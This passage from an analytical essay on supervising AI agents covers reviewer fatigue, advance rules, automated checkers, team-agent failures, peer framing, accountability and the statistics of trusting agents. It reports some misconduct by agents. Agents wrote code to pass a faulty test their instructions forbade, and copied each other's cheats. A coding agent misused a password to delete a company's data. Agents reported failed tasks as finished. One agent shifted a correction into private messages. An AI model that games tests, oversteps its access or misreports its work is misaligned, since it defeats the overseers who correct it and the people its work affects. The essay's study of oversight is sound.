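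There is also evidence that supervising an agent can improve a person's results. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people used websites designed to manipulate them, for example through hidden terms. They were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But dividing their attention between the agent's plan and its actions tired them and made them less aware of the tricks on the page.

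The largest body of evidence on people working with AI is about earlier systems. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did "significantly worse than the best of humans or AI alone", as Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* reports, though still better than people alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

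In most of these experiments, an AI system advised a person who then made the decision, so they don't measure how well people supervise an agent that acts for itself. The pattern is still a useful guide to what a supervisor should check. The research manager knows that the funder dislikes surprises and that a particular student is close to giving up, so she can improve on the agent's decisions about both, but probably not on its arithmetic. As agents get better at more tasks, there will be fewer things worth asking her to check.

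### Rules that legitimise bad systems, and people who take the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. For example, a welfare office that would never let unreliable software cut off a family's benefits on its own may accept it if a caseworker has to confirm each decision. But if the caseworker confirms nearly all of them, the software is still effectively making the decisions.

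Green wanted agencies to justify using such software at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review, rather than run the software unsupervised. Similarly, if an agent's work needs a check that nobody can perform, a company has a reason not to give the agent that work. Failed supervision is a poor reason to let an agent work unsupervised, unless the agent is good enough to be trusted alone.

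A supervisor who can't supervise effectively may also take the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's 2019 account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

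A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is close to what she describes. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little to keep safety drivers attentive, though their tendency to stop paying attention was known. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

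Vasquez was partly at fault, so the case is less clear-cut than Elish's phrase suggests. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, as Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier. Only Vasquez faced a criminal penalty.

Office work can put people in the same position. In the overnight recruitment example, the Dublin recruiter might approve 320 rejections in ten minutes because she has a meeting at half past nine. If the agent turns out to have rejected applicants unfairly, her name will be beside every decision in the log. She may lose her job, although the company remains liable to the applicants.

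Faas and colleagues set out four conditions, from earlier work by Sterz and others, that offer a fair test of whether someone is a real supervisor. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state (they aren't exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. A recruiter with ten minutes for 320 decisions fails at least the second condition, because she can't learn enough about any of them. The responsibility then belongs to whoever set her timetable.

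### Setting the rules beforehand

The main reply to these criticisms is that they apply most strongly to live supervision. Baum and colleagues would have the manager put most of her effort into advance supervision and into inspecting the results, which she uses to revise her rules. She would still intervene live, but mainly when one of those rules requires the agent to hand a matter to her.

They base the account on a philosophical theory of meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. It sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that different reasons would lead to different behaviour. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral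 responsibility for it.

Whether people can supervise an agent well enough depends largely on which reasons it responds to. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and merge without trouble, yet drive in a way that doesn't fit its owner's preference for arriving safely over arriving quickly. It responds to the immediate reasons but not the broader one. The correspondence agent did the same when most of the people it refused were students. The manager has to give the agent the broader reason beforehand, in a form that affects what it does.

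She can test whether the agent responds to a rule by adding one, such as that students come before journalists, and running last week's requests through two copies of the agent, one with the rule and one without. If both copies turn away the same people, the rule isn't affecting the agent's decisions, even if the agent acknowledges it.

Baum and colleagues describe four ways in which the arrangement can fail. The table applies them to this rule.

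| Failure | What happens | Who should answer for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The manager never writes down that students come first | The manager |
| Translation | The software turns "students first, unless a deadline is close" into a fixed ranking and loses the exception | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the rule in the right form and breaks it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the record of refusals, or nobody could make sense of it | The manager if she didn't read it, the provider if it was unreadable |

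This division is fairer than blaming the last person to approve the action. In practice, providers and managers will often dispute it, since a provider can say that the rule was vague and a manager can say that any assistant would have understood it. Baum and colleagues accept that both may be fully accountable for the same harm. They leave teams of several agents, and agents with several managers, for later work, though many companies already have both.

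They also take seriously the worry that advance supervision creates an illusion of control. It produces rules, logs and dated revision histories, and a company can keep all of these in perfect order without affecting what the agent does. They think their framework makes this illusion easier to recognise, but they don't claim that it prevents it. They say the right response is to postpone using a system if nobody can make it properly overseeable.

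The developers in the interview study show how easily the illusion arises. They worked hard on plans with their agents, which is advance supervision, and then treated the plan as a description of what the agent had done. Someone still has to pay attention and check whether the agent followed a written rule, unless the rule is a limit that software enforces. A cap of $60,000 a day, for example, works even when the accounts manager isn't watching.

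Advance supervision also lacks direct experimental support. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account, and none of these studies compared teams that wrote detailed rules with teams that approved each action. The argument for advance supervision is mostly that approving each action works badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as "already showing strain" and reports growing support for a mixture of methods, such as reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting an agent partway through. The organisation would choose among them based on the task's length and stakes.

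### Testing the supervisor

A company can measure how well its reviewers are doing. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine, and record who spots them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes in agents' output in the same way, to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who starts to miss them needs a break, a different task or more training.

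Planting mistakes lets the wholesaler estimate the catch rate used in the payment formula. If it plants 20 wrong invoices over a few months and the reviewer catches 16, the best estimate is 80%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Planting also makes mistakes more common, which, based on Wolfe's results, should keep her more alert to the real ones. The wholesaler must make sure it doesn't pay any of the planted invoices.

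Other signs are easier to collect. If the time a reviewer spends on each decision falls while her approval rate stays the same, or if she spends no longer on complicated decisions than on simple ones, she has probably stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is surveillance of employees, which managers could use to judge performance. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can also leave the page open without reading it, though she would find it harder to fake catching a planted mistake.

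Some of their other proposals change the reviewer's job. A reviewer can record her own view before she sees the agent's, to guard against anchoring. The company can have her do some of the work without AI so that she keeps the skill. It can also choose reviewers who gain nothing when the agent's work is approved. All of these take time, and Mitchell and colleagues list them as promising methods rather than a tested package.

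### AI supervising AI

If people are weak checkers, AI might do the checking instead. Anthropic tried its automated check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and did no worse as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that it had allowed.

These figures also show that a human reviewer would add little to the check, because people missed most of the commands it missed. Together, the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands the check missed, a lower share than they caught overall.

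Anthropic reports a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's data, has also built an automated reviewer. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading requests after they have seen enough of them.

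Supervising a team takes more than blocking obviously dangerous commands, however. A supervisor also has to notice harm that no single action reveals, and agents have done much worse at that. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's models. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but they couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Even treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

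The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' software, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. With the other four models, the gap ranged from about one point to 36. On a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a company can't tell from one task how a team will behave on the next.

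Much of the problem was diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that someone else will call an ambulance. Each agent looked after its own part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole system, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the news task.

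Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and authorised to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's teams back to about the level of a single agent. So AI can supervise AI in some respects, but in this experiment it worked well only after people had built a supervisor with real authority into the team, much as human organisations learned to do with safety officers.

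Agents that see each other's work may also pick up each other's habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. Some cheated by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

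Those first cheats can't have been imitation. Vaid traced them to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In Baum and colleagues' terms, this was partly a failure of specification, since whoever wrote the instructions had announced a reward for the behavior they banned. A person could have found the problem with little effort by testing the wording on a few agents beforehand.

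From the second round on, the whole team could copy a successful cheat, because the record listed the code each teammate had submitted in the round before and labelled it as accepted if it passed the tests. A company that wants one agent to check others should therefore show the checker the work, but it may be safer to withhold the history of which tricks got through. The checker should probably also run on a different model from the agents it checks, so that it is less likely to share their blind spots.

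People still have to decide what even a good AI checker should block, plant mistakes to find out what it misses, and handle the cases it escalates. These jobs suit people better than approving commands all day, because they come up less often and allow time to think. Where Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, it requires human oversight however good the checker is.

AI may also make the remaining human checks easier. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI monitors can find important choices an agent made without telling its user, and point to evidence the user can verify. In the aquarium task, such a monitor would tell the user that the agent had guessed the child's price and show her the step where it did so. She would still have to decide whether a guess was good enough, but she wouldn't have to find it herself.

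## What it means to treat a machine as a peer

*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) assumes that AI agents will eventually work with people "as peers/teammates and not merely as tools". Teammates are not always peers. The captain and first officer of an airliner are teammates, but only the captain has command. Whether the arguments for supervision rule out a machine peer depends on what "peer" means.

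### Four senses of "peer"

In one sense, peers depend on each other's work. The correspondence agent and the research manager already do.

In another sense, peers have an equal say in decisions, so neither can overrule the other. Two partners in a small law firm are peers in this sense if both must agree before the firm takes on a client. The agent would be the manager's peer in the same way if it could block the manager's decision to accept an invitation.

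Peers may be equally accountable for their results. They may also have the standing of colleagues, which entitles them to courtesy, a chance to be heard and credit for their work.

People are often peers in one of these senses but not the others. A company and its supplier depend on each other without being colleagues, and a director who misses every board meeting has little say in practice but is still accountable for neglecting the job. A team can therefore treat an agent as a peer in one sense without doing so in the others. The table shows how the arguments for supervision apply to each sense.

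| Sense of "peer" | Reliability and honesty | Law | Professional duty | Company policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual dependence | Limit it to work where the team can absorb a failure | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Limits it through the agent's access |
| Equal say | Limit it while agents err or overstep | Defeats it where a person must decide or be able to override | Defeats it where a professional vouches for the work | Limits it through approvals and stop controls |
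| Answerability | Weaken it, because an agent's account of its work may be false | Defeats it | Defeats it | Defeats it by naming a human owner |
| Standing as a colleague | Leave it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it mostly to each team |

The arguments for supervising AI agents leave mutual dependence almost unaffected, since firms rely every day on people whose work they check. The arguments count most strongly against treating agents as answerable for their work. Better agents wouldn't change that, because even an agent that never made a mistake couldn't hold a lawyer's licence or pay damages. Most of the dispute is about equal say, which some of the arguments would only limit and others would rule out.

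### A robot that asks for advice

The idea of a machine peer is older than language models. In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) proposed a new way to drive robots from a distance. Operators normally steered a robot directly or gave it goals and watched. Under collaborative control, the human is no longer always in charge. The robot "works as a peer and makes requests of the human". The system treats the human as an imprecise, limited source of information, like a noisy sensor.

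*Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* describes an office test in which Fong, Thorpe and Baur put a cardboard cat in a robot's path. When its sonar detected an obstacle, the robot stopped, sent the operator a camera image and asked whether it was safe to drive forward. The operator could see that it was, and the robot carried on without a detour.

*Robot as Partner*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, describes a system that rated its users for accuracy, giving a novice 30, a scientist 50 and an expert 100. Each question required a minimum score. Anyone could answer a request to come over and help with stalled motors, but only an expert could answer whether to switch off the safeguards when the robot had stopped to avoid a collision. If nobody replied, the robot could start to act more independently.

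Despite the word "peer", the robot depended on its operator and could influence how to reach a goal, but not which goal to pursue. In Fong's *Collaborative Control*, a set of slides proposing a doctoral thesis, the robot can follow, modify or ignore advice and negotiate over who has control, but it still follows the higher-level strategy that the human sets. The later papers refer to partners, "if not peers".

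In a user study, Fong and colleagues found that people could grow tired of answering the robot's questions, a drawback that users of today's agents would recognise. Experts tired of the questions more than novices did, though the experts said the questions kept them engaged. The dialogue could also lead users to personify the robot.

### Defending the team metaphor

In 2020 Isabella Seeber and colleagues published *Machines as Teammates*, a paper about what would happen if AI systems became teammates rather than tools. Sixty-five collaboration researchers contributed 819 questions, and twelve of them sorted these into three areas of design: the machine, the way people and machines collaborate, and the institutions around them. The twelve also listed 17 "dualities", effects that could turn out to be benefits or harms. The paper is a research agenda and does not claim that machines deserve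 equal authority.

The National Academies committee defended the teammate metaphor more firmly, though it too did not argue for giving machines equal authority. It conceded that AI systems fell well short of what an effective teammate needs, but thought that listing those needs would give designers something to aim for. It also pointed to the search after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, which combined people, trained dogs and drones. A dog can be an important part of such a team without searching the way a person would or helping to run the operation.

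The committee gives two reasons for the general view that the human should be in charge. People are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and they work better when they are closely engaged. The second reason is about performance, so evidence could overturn it for a particular task, but the first would still hold.

### The case for tools

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor. According to the committee's summary of his argument, designers may be unable to deliver a perfect teammate, and users who expect one may be misled. He prefers terms such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the system serves human goals and people remain in control. A manager who thinks of her agent as a colleague may assume that it understands things she never told it, whereas if she thought of it as an elaborate mail filter, she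 would probably expect to configure it and check its work.

But the word "tool" can mislead her too. Someone who expects a tool to do only what she asks may not think to limit what it can access. The coding agent at PocketOS went looking for a password in an unrelated file, which no ordinary tool would do.

Other critics doubt that machines can do what teams require. In 2004, Gary Klein and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They argued that joint work rests on a largely unspoken agreement among team members to pursue shared goals, keep their understanding aligned and warn each other when they can no longer do their part. They doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could fully enter into such an agreement. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them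 untrustworthy and reject them as teammates.

Language models partly answer this objection, since an agent can now discuss a goal, ask what someone meant and change its plan. The duty to warn others is harder for an agent to meet. If it reports a failed task as finished, it breaks the agreement when its colleagues most need it to be kept. But Klein and colleagues were partly setting a target for engineers, and an agent could come close enough to it to be useful without having a sense of self.

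### An agent in more than 20 teams

Most research on AI teammates has used short tasks and groups of strangers. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) instead studies Team Agent, which real teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent had its own account in the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams, and produced over 11,000 responses. It could act unprompted, for example by filing a bug after reading a chat or by messaging someone privately about their tone.

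All the authors work at Google, including the agent's developers. A separate group of researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams and did not share the raw interviews with the developers.

Much of the trouble came from rules that nobody had written down. The agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it confidently quoted old notes and mistook successive drafts for contradictions. One team's developers arrived in the morning to find many comments about these supposed errors. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs and posted a link to a poster that its maker wasn't ready to show anyone. A human colleague would have known to ask before sharing the poster. Limiting the agent's access to what it needed would hardly have prevented this mistake, because the poster was in the team's own folder.

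The agent also changed how people depended on each other. One participant said colleagues had stopped answering requests for help in the chat because a reply from the agent made it look like someone was handling the problem. Some users moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. Others found the agent very useful. It recovered a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, which a technical lead then approved.

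Users disagreed about what the agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul", while a manager on another said teammates are human and the agent isn't. One person compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. Some resented its attempts to direct them, but others, including the manager who had refused to call it a teammate, wanted it to challenge them.

In one case, an engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking. It replied privately that, as a team member, it would prefer not to receive such feedback in public. The lead was impressed, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. Treating an agent as a peer in this way can interfere with supervision. If staff start to correct it only in private, its other users may never learn that it was wrong.

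Several participants thought an agent should earn its freedom, as a new employee does. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks in an internal chat, where mistakes were easy to correct. Another user complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". But the agent's abilities were more uneven than a person's usually are. It could be excellent at finding bugs and poor at judging when to speak, so success at one kind of task was weak evidence that it would succeed at another. When a user told it to respond less, it agreed, but she couldn't see what had changed in its memory.

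Qadri and colleagues conclude that such an agent is a new kind of "non-human organizational actor", distinct from both a tool and a teammate, and that it needs its own permissions and a clear chain of responsibility. Their term avoids the expectations attached to "tool" and "teammate". But seventeen interviews at one company that was keen on AI can't show how common these reactions are. The developers had also deliberately made this agent friendly and highly proactive. A quieter agent might have avoided many of the complaints, though someone would still have had to be responsible for what it did.

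People who agree that humans should stay in control can mean different things by it. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared two Reddit communities during about their first week of activity. In one, for people running their own agents, control mostly meant permissions and limits on what an agent could do. In the other, about a social network for agents, it had more to do with whether to trust what agents posted and who was responsible for it. A stop button would help limit what agents do but would do little to settle questions of trust and responsibility.

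### What workers want from people and from AI

A much larger study, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), compared what Microsoft employees want from human and AI colleagues. Interviews with 22 employees produced a list of 75 qualities, such as reliability, curiosity and sharing credit. In a survey, 732 people then rated how important these were in a human colleague, and another 802 rated them for an AI colleague. Each person rated only part of the list.

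People wanted 38 of the 75 qualities about equally from human and AI teammates, 18 more strongly from humans, and 19 more strongly from AI. They especially wanted AI to have relevant knowledge, be open about its sources and uncertainty, and be willing to disagree, while they wanted humans to own the result and be accountable for it. In 59% of the comments explaining ratings of AI on ownership and related qualities, people said that accountability had to remain human.

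Seventeen qualities were contested for AI, meaning that a clear minority of respondents, more than 10%, thought them unimportant or harmful. Because the threshold was low, most respondents may still have wanted a quality the study calls contested. Ten of the seventeen concerned warmth and recognition, six concerned influence over how people work together, such as settling conflicts or taking the initiative, and one was taking ownership.

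Respondents saw AI as more than a tool, though. When asked how much working with it had felt like working with a co-worker, they answered 3.6 out of 5 on average, between "somewhat" and "quite a bit". They seem able to accept an agent as a colleague of sorts while refusing to let it take responsibility for the outcome. One interviewee objected to letting AI decide because, if it makes a choice that she should have made, she is still responsible and has to clean up the mess.

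These are the views of people at one company that sells AI, and only about one in ten of those invited replied. They are also preferences, so they can't establish who is able to answer for a decision. But they suggest that a company would meet resistance if it let an agent make the final decision and left its staff with the consequences.

### Colleagues who check each other

An agent can be supervised and still be a peer, because human peers check each other all the time. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) cites a standard list of the skills that human teams need, which includes monitoring one another's performance and providing backup. At many software companies, even a senior programmer can't release a change until a colleague has approved it.

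Airlines learned that captains and their crews need to check each other, even though the captain has the final authority. In December 1978 the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing gear problem. The captain didn't respond adequately to the other crew members' remarks about fuel, and the aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended training captains to listen and other crew members to be more assertive, and such training later became standard.

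A supervisor has more powers than a colleague who checks work. A programmer reviewing a colleague's code can reject it, and the colleague may review hers the next day. The research manager can also rewrite her agent's instructions, restrict its access to files or switch it off, while the agent can only warn her about a mistake.

A company could make the relationship more equal. The wholesaler might let its agent block a clerk's payment to any recently changed bank account until a second employee has looked at it. The agent would then have a veto over a person. The National Academies report lists this arrangement, in which AI limits what a human does, as one way of combining humans and AI. Similarly, the flight software on Airbus airliners normally refuses commands that would stall the aircraft.

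The wholesaler could withdraw the agent's veto whenever it liked, but it could also withdraw the clerk's right to make payments, because both powers come from the employer. Employees are peers of each other but not of the company that employs them. So the arguments for supervision require someone with authority to supervise the agent, but not everyone on its team has to do so. If a company gave Team Agent one owner, the other eight people would no longer be its bosses and could work with it much as they do with a colleague who reports to a different manager.

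### When the agent is the better judge

One participant in the Google study asked whether an agent that always had the right answer should be free to interrupt. No agent is that good, but many will make fewer mistakes than their supervisors at particular tasks. Suppose the manager and her agent both judge whether each of 2,000 requests needs a reply that day. She is right 85% of the time, the agent is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If *a* and *m* are the chances that the agent and the manager are right, then when they disagree, the chance that the agent is right is

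a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + m(1 − a)]

She and the agent disagree about 370 requests, and the agent is right about 285 of them, or 77%. If she overruled it every time, the number of mistakes would rise from 100 to 300. On these figures, she should defer to the agent unless she has a particular reason not to.

Sometimes she will judge better than the agent. Suppose 200 of the requests come from people she knows well, and she is right about 99% of those, while the agent is still right about 95%. When they disagree about one of these, she has an 84% chance of being right. If she decided those 200 and left the rest to the agent, the total would fall from 100 mistakes to 92. The gain is small, and it depends on her knowing which requests she judges better. The experiments in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone suggest that this is hard to know.

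Fong and colleagues' robot might need to weigh an operator's answer instead of taking it at face value, particularly when a novice was answering a question about safety. In such a system, deference depends on whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right about the question.

Being right more often is a reason for others to believe you, but it may not entitle you to decide. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone has legitimate authority over you if following their directions would help you act on your own reasons better than following your own judgement would. The manager wants to avoid missing urgent messages, and she would miss fewer by following the agent, so the agent could pass Raz's main test for authority over that part of her work. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well.

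David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that expertise alone doesn't make anyone the boss. Workplaces generally apply the same principle. A junior analyst who is right more often than her director doesn't acquire the director's powers, although a sensible director will listen to her. The director's authority comes from being appointed and from the staff agreeing to work under it.

Estlund's view fits agents better, for the same reason that it fits the analyst. An agent's good judgement gives the company a reason to delegate decisions to it, and the delegation gives it authority. The manager might decide in advance to follow its ranking of urgent messages except in cases she has listed. She would be using her own authority to set that rule, and she could revise it later. Even if an agent predicted the funder's reaction better than she did, it would have no claim to decide whether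 pleasing the funder was worth giving up her Fridays.

Keeping the final word with a less accurate person can harm others, however, such as patients whose doctor wrongly overrules a better diagnostic system. A hospital can reduce the harm by asking doctors to record a reason whenever they overrule the system, and by checking later whether the doctor was right. Where overruling mostly makes things worse, even an equal say would give the doctor too much influence over the diagnosis, and the reliability argument would support giving the machine more. The patient would still decide whether to have the operation.

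An agent with the right answer should generally be able to offer it, just as the first officer should speak up about fuel. But even correct interruptions take up people's attention. In the Google study, one participant thought the agent's constant messages had made the team's chat less focused. A team may therefore reasonably ask an agent to stay silent about small mistakes.

### Whether a machine can be answerable

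A manager who can overrule an agent can fairly be asked why she did or didn't. If the agent had the final word and she still had to answer for the result, she would be like the recruiter who is blamed for decisions she couldn't examine. Holding the agent accountable instead would solve this, if that were possible.

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can answer for what such machines do. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises as follows:

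1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Nobody can do this for some machines that learn.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow argued that no one could fairly hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible for a war crime the weapon committed. The machine couldn't be held responsible because punishing something that can't suffer achieves nothing. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

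Critics such as Daniel Tigard, who argued in 2021 that there is no such gap, think our ordinary ways of holding people responsible can cope. The argument for a gap is weakest at its first step. A dog owner may not foresee that her dog will bite a particular postman on a particular day, but she knows that dogs bite and can keep hers on a lead. Similarly, nobody at PocketOS foresaw that its agent would delete the customer database, but people could foresee that an agent might misuse a password that opened the whole account. The companies involved could have limited the password or delayed deletions.

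Some harm will still occur when everyone has taken reasonable care, and blaming anyone for it may be unfair. This is the strongest part of Matthias's argument. But people can be answerable for harm without being at fault, and Maximilian Kiener has argued that they can also willingly take responsibility they would otherwise not have. The victim can therefore still have someone to turn to when nobody is to blame.

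Other philosophers question the third step. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be accountable without being responsible, since people can correct, disconnect or delete it when it does harm. In 2021, Christian List compared AI systems to companies and other organised groups. If a group can be responsible because it can understand the moral choice it faces and act on its judgement, an AI system with the same abilities might be responsible too.

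List's comparison shows that being human isn't obviously necessary for responsibility. But the people who own and run a company can lose money, jobs and reputation when it does wrong, and an AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. Deleting an agent may protect future customers, but this is more like recalling a faulty car than holding someone to account.

People harmed by an agent may want an explanation, compensation and an assurance that the same thing won't happen again. The agent can't reliably explain its actions and has no money to pay them. The assurance has to come from the provider, which can correct the model.

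Legislators could in principle give agents money to pay claims, but they can't make an agent care whether it pays them. That could change if future machines developed interests of their own, though philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. With the agents of 2026, a company that gives a machine an equal say still needs a person to answer for decisions she may not have made. The company should get her agreement beforehand and give her the power to end the arrangement.

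## How long supervision should last, and what would justify ending it

A company supervises an agent for several reasons, which stop applying at different times, so supervision has no single end date. The research manager might stop approving each of her agent's meeting requests after three months but still read every reply to the funder a year later. She might also keep her written limits on meeting requests and her Friday check of the log.

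| Reason for supervising | What would end it | What is likely to last longest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent makes mistakes | A failure rate so low that checks cost more than they save | Inspecting a sample afterwards |
| The agent may overstep or misreport | Good evidence of how it behaves when nobody is checking | Limits in software, and logs it can't edit |
| A law requires a person | New legislation | Whatever the law names |
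| A professional vouches for the work | A change in the profession's rules or its standard of care | Her own check |
| One mistake could ruin the firm | Nothing the agent does, as long as it can spend or delete | Caps and permissions |
| Somebody must answer for the result | An agent that can answer for itself | A named owner |

Better agents weaken only the top two reasons for supervision. The measures that last longest also tend to take little effort. A daily payment cap takes minutes to set, so hardly any improvement in the agent would justify removing it. Approving every action takes the most work, so it should usually be the first measure dropped.

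### When a check stops paying

Let *p* be the agent's success rate on some kind of task, *d* the share of its failures that a check catches, *L* the average loss from a failure and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays while

(1 − p) × d × L > c

This is the wholesaler's payment formula in a more general form. Suppose the wholesaler also has an agent write 20 price quotations a day. A wrong quotation costs $10,000 on average, and a colleague's check costs $30 and catches 60% of the wrong ones. If the agent gets 99% right, each check saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $60, and is worth making. At 99.9% it saves $6, and the wholesaler loses $24 every time someone checks. The break-even success rate is

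p* = 1 − c / (d × L)

which comes to 99.5% here. It would be 95% if a wrong quotation cost $1,000, and 99.995% if it cost $1 million. The same agent can therefore need checking on large orders and not on small ones.

People miss more errors as errors get rarer, so *d* will probably fall as the agent improves. If it fell to 40%, the break-even rate would drop to 99.25%, and the wholesaler should stop checking a little sooner. That would make financial sense, but it wouldn't be evidence that the agent is safe. Suppose the agent were right only 90% of the time and the colleague caught only 10% of its mistakes. Each check would save an average of $100, well above its cost, but the mistakes she missed would still cost an average of $900 a quotation. The formula only compares checking with not checking, so the wholesaler can't use it to decide whether the agent should have the job at all.

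The value of *d* should also include only failures that nothing else would catch. Suppose a program compares each quotation with the price list for a few cents and catches 70% of the mistakes. If the agent gets 99% of quotations right, only 0.3% of those that reach the colleague are wrong, and her $30 check saves at most $18. The human check therefore costs more than it saves well before the agent reaches 99.5%, although somebody still has to supervise the program.

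This calculation covers only the average losses that the firm itself bears. *L* should also include a rejected job applicant's loss, even if she never sues. Any legal duty to have a person review decisions applies regardless of the result.

### How much evidence a high success rate needs

An agent with a true failure rate of *f* gets through *n* independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−fn) when *f* is small. That probability falls to 5% when *fn* equals ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* clean trials, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

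3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the wholesaler, 600 clean quotations would put the failure rate below the break-even 0.5%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 clean trials.

A trial counts as clean only if someone checked it and would have noticed a failure. If the colleague catches 60% of mistakes, the bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n, and the wholesaler needs 1,000 quotations instead of 600. At 20 a day, that takes ten weeks. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take 50,000 quotations, or about ten years.

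Good agents can also fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks, five times better than the wholesaler needs, would still have a 45% chance of at least one detected failure in those 1,000 quotations. The wholesaler could get the same confidence by planning a longer trial of about 1,600 quotations and allowing one detected failure.

Firms that use the same agent could pool their records. A hundred wholesalers would collect 50,000 quotations in five weeks. But the arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent, and copies of a model tend to fail on the same things. A thousand nearly identical quotations may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones. Pooling helps most when the firms' work is varied enough to expose different faults, but similar enough that one firm's record applies to another firm's work.

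### How a record goes out of date

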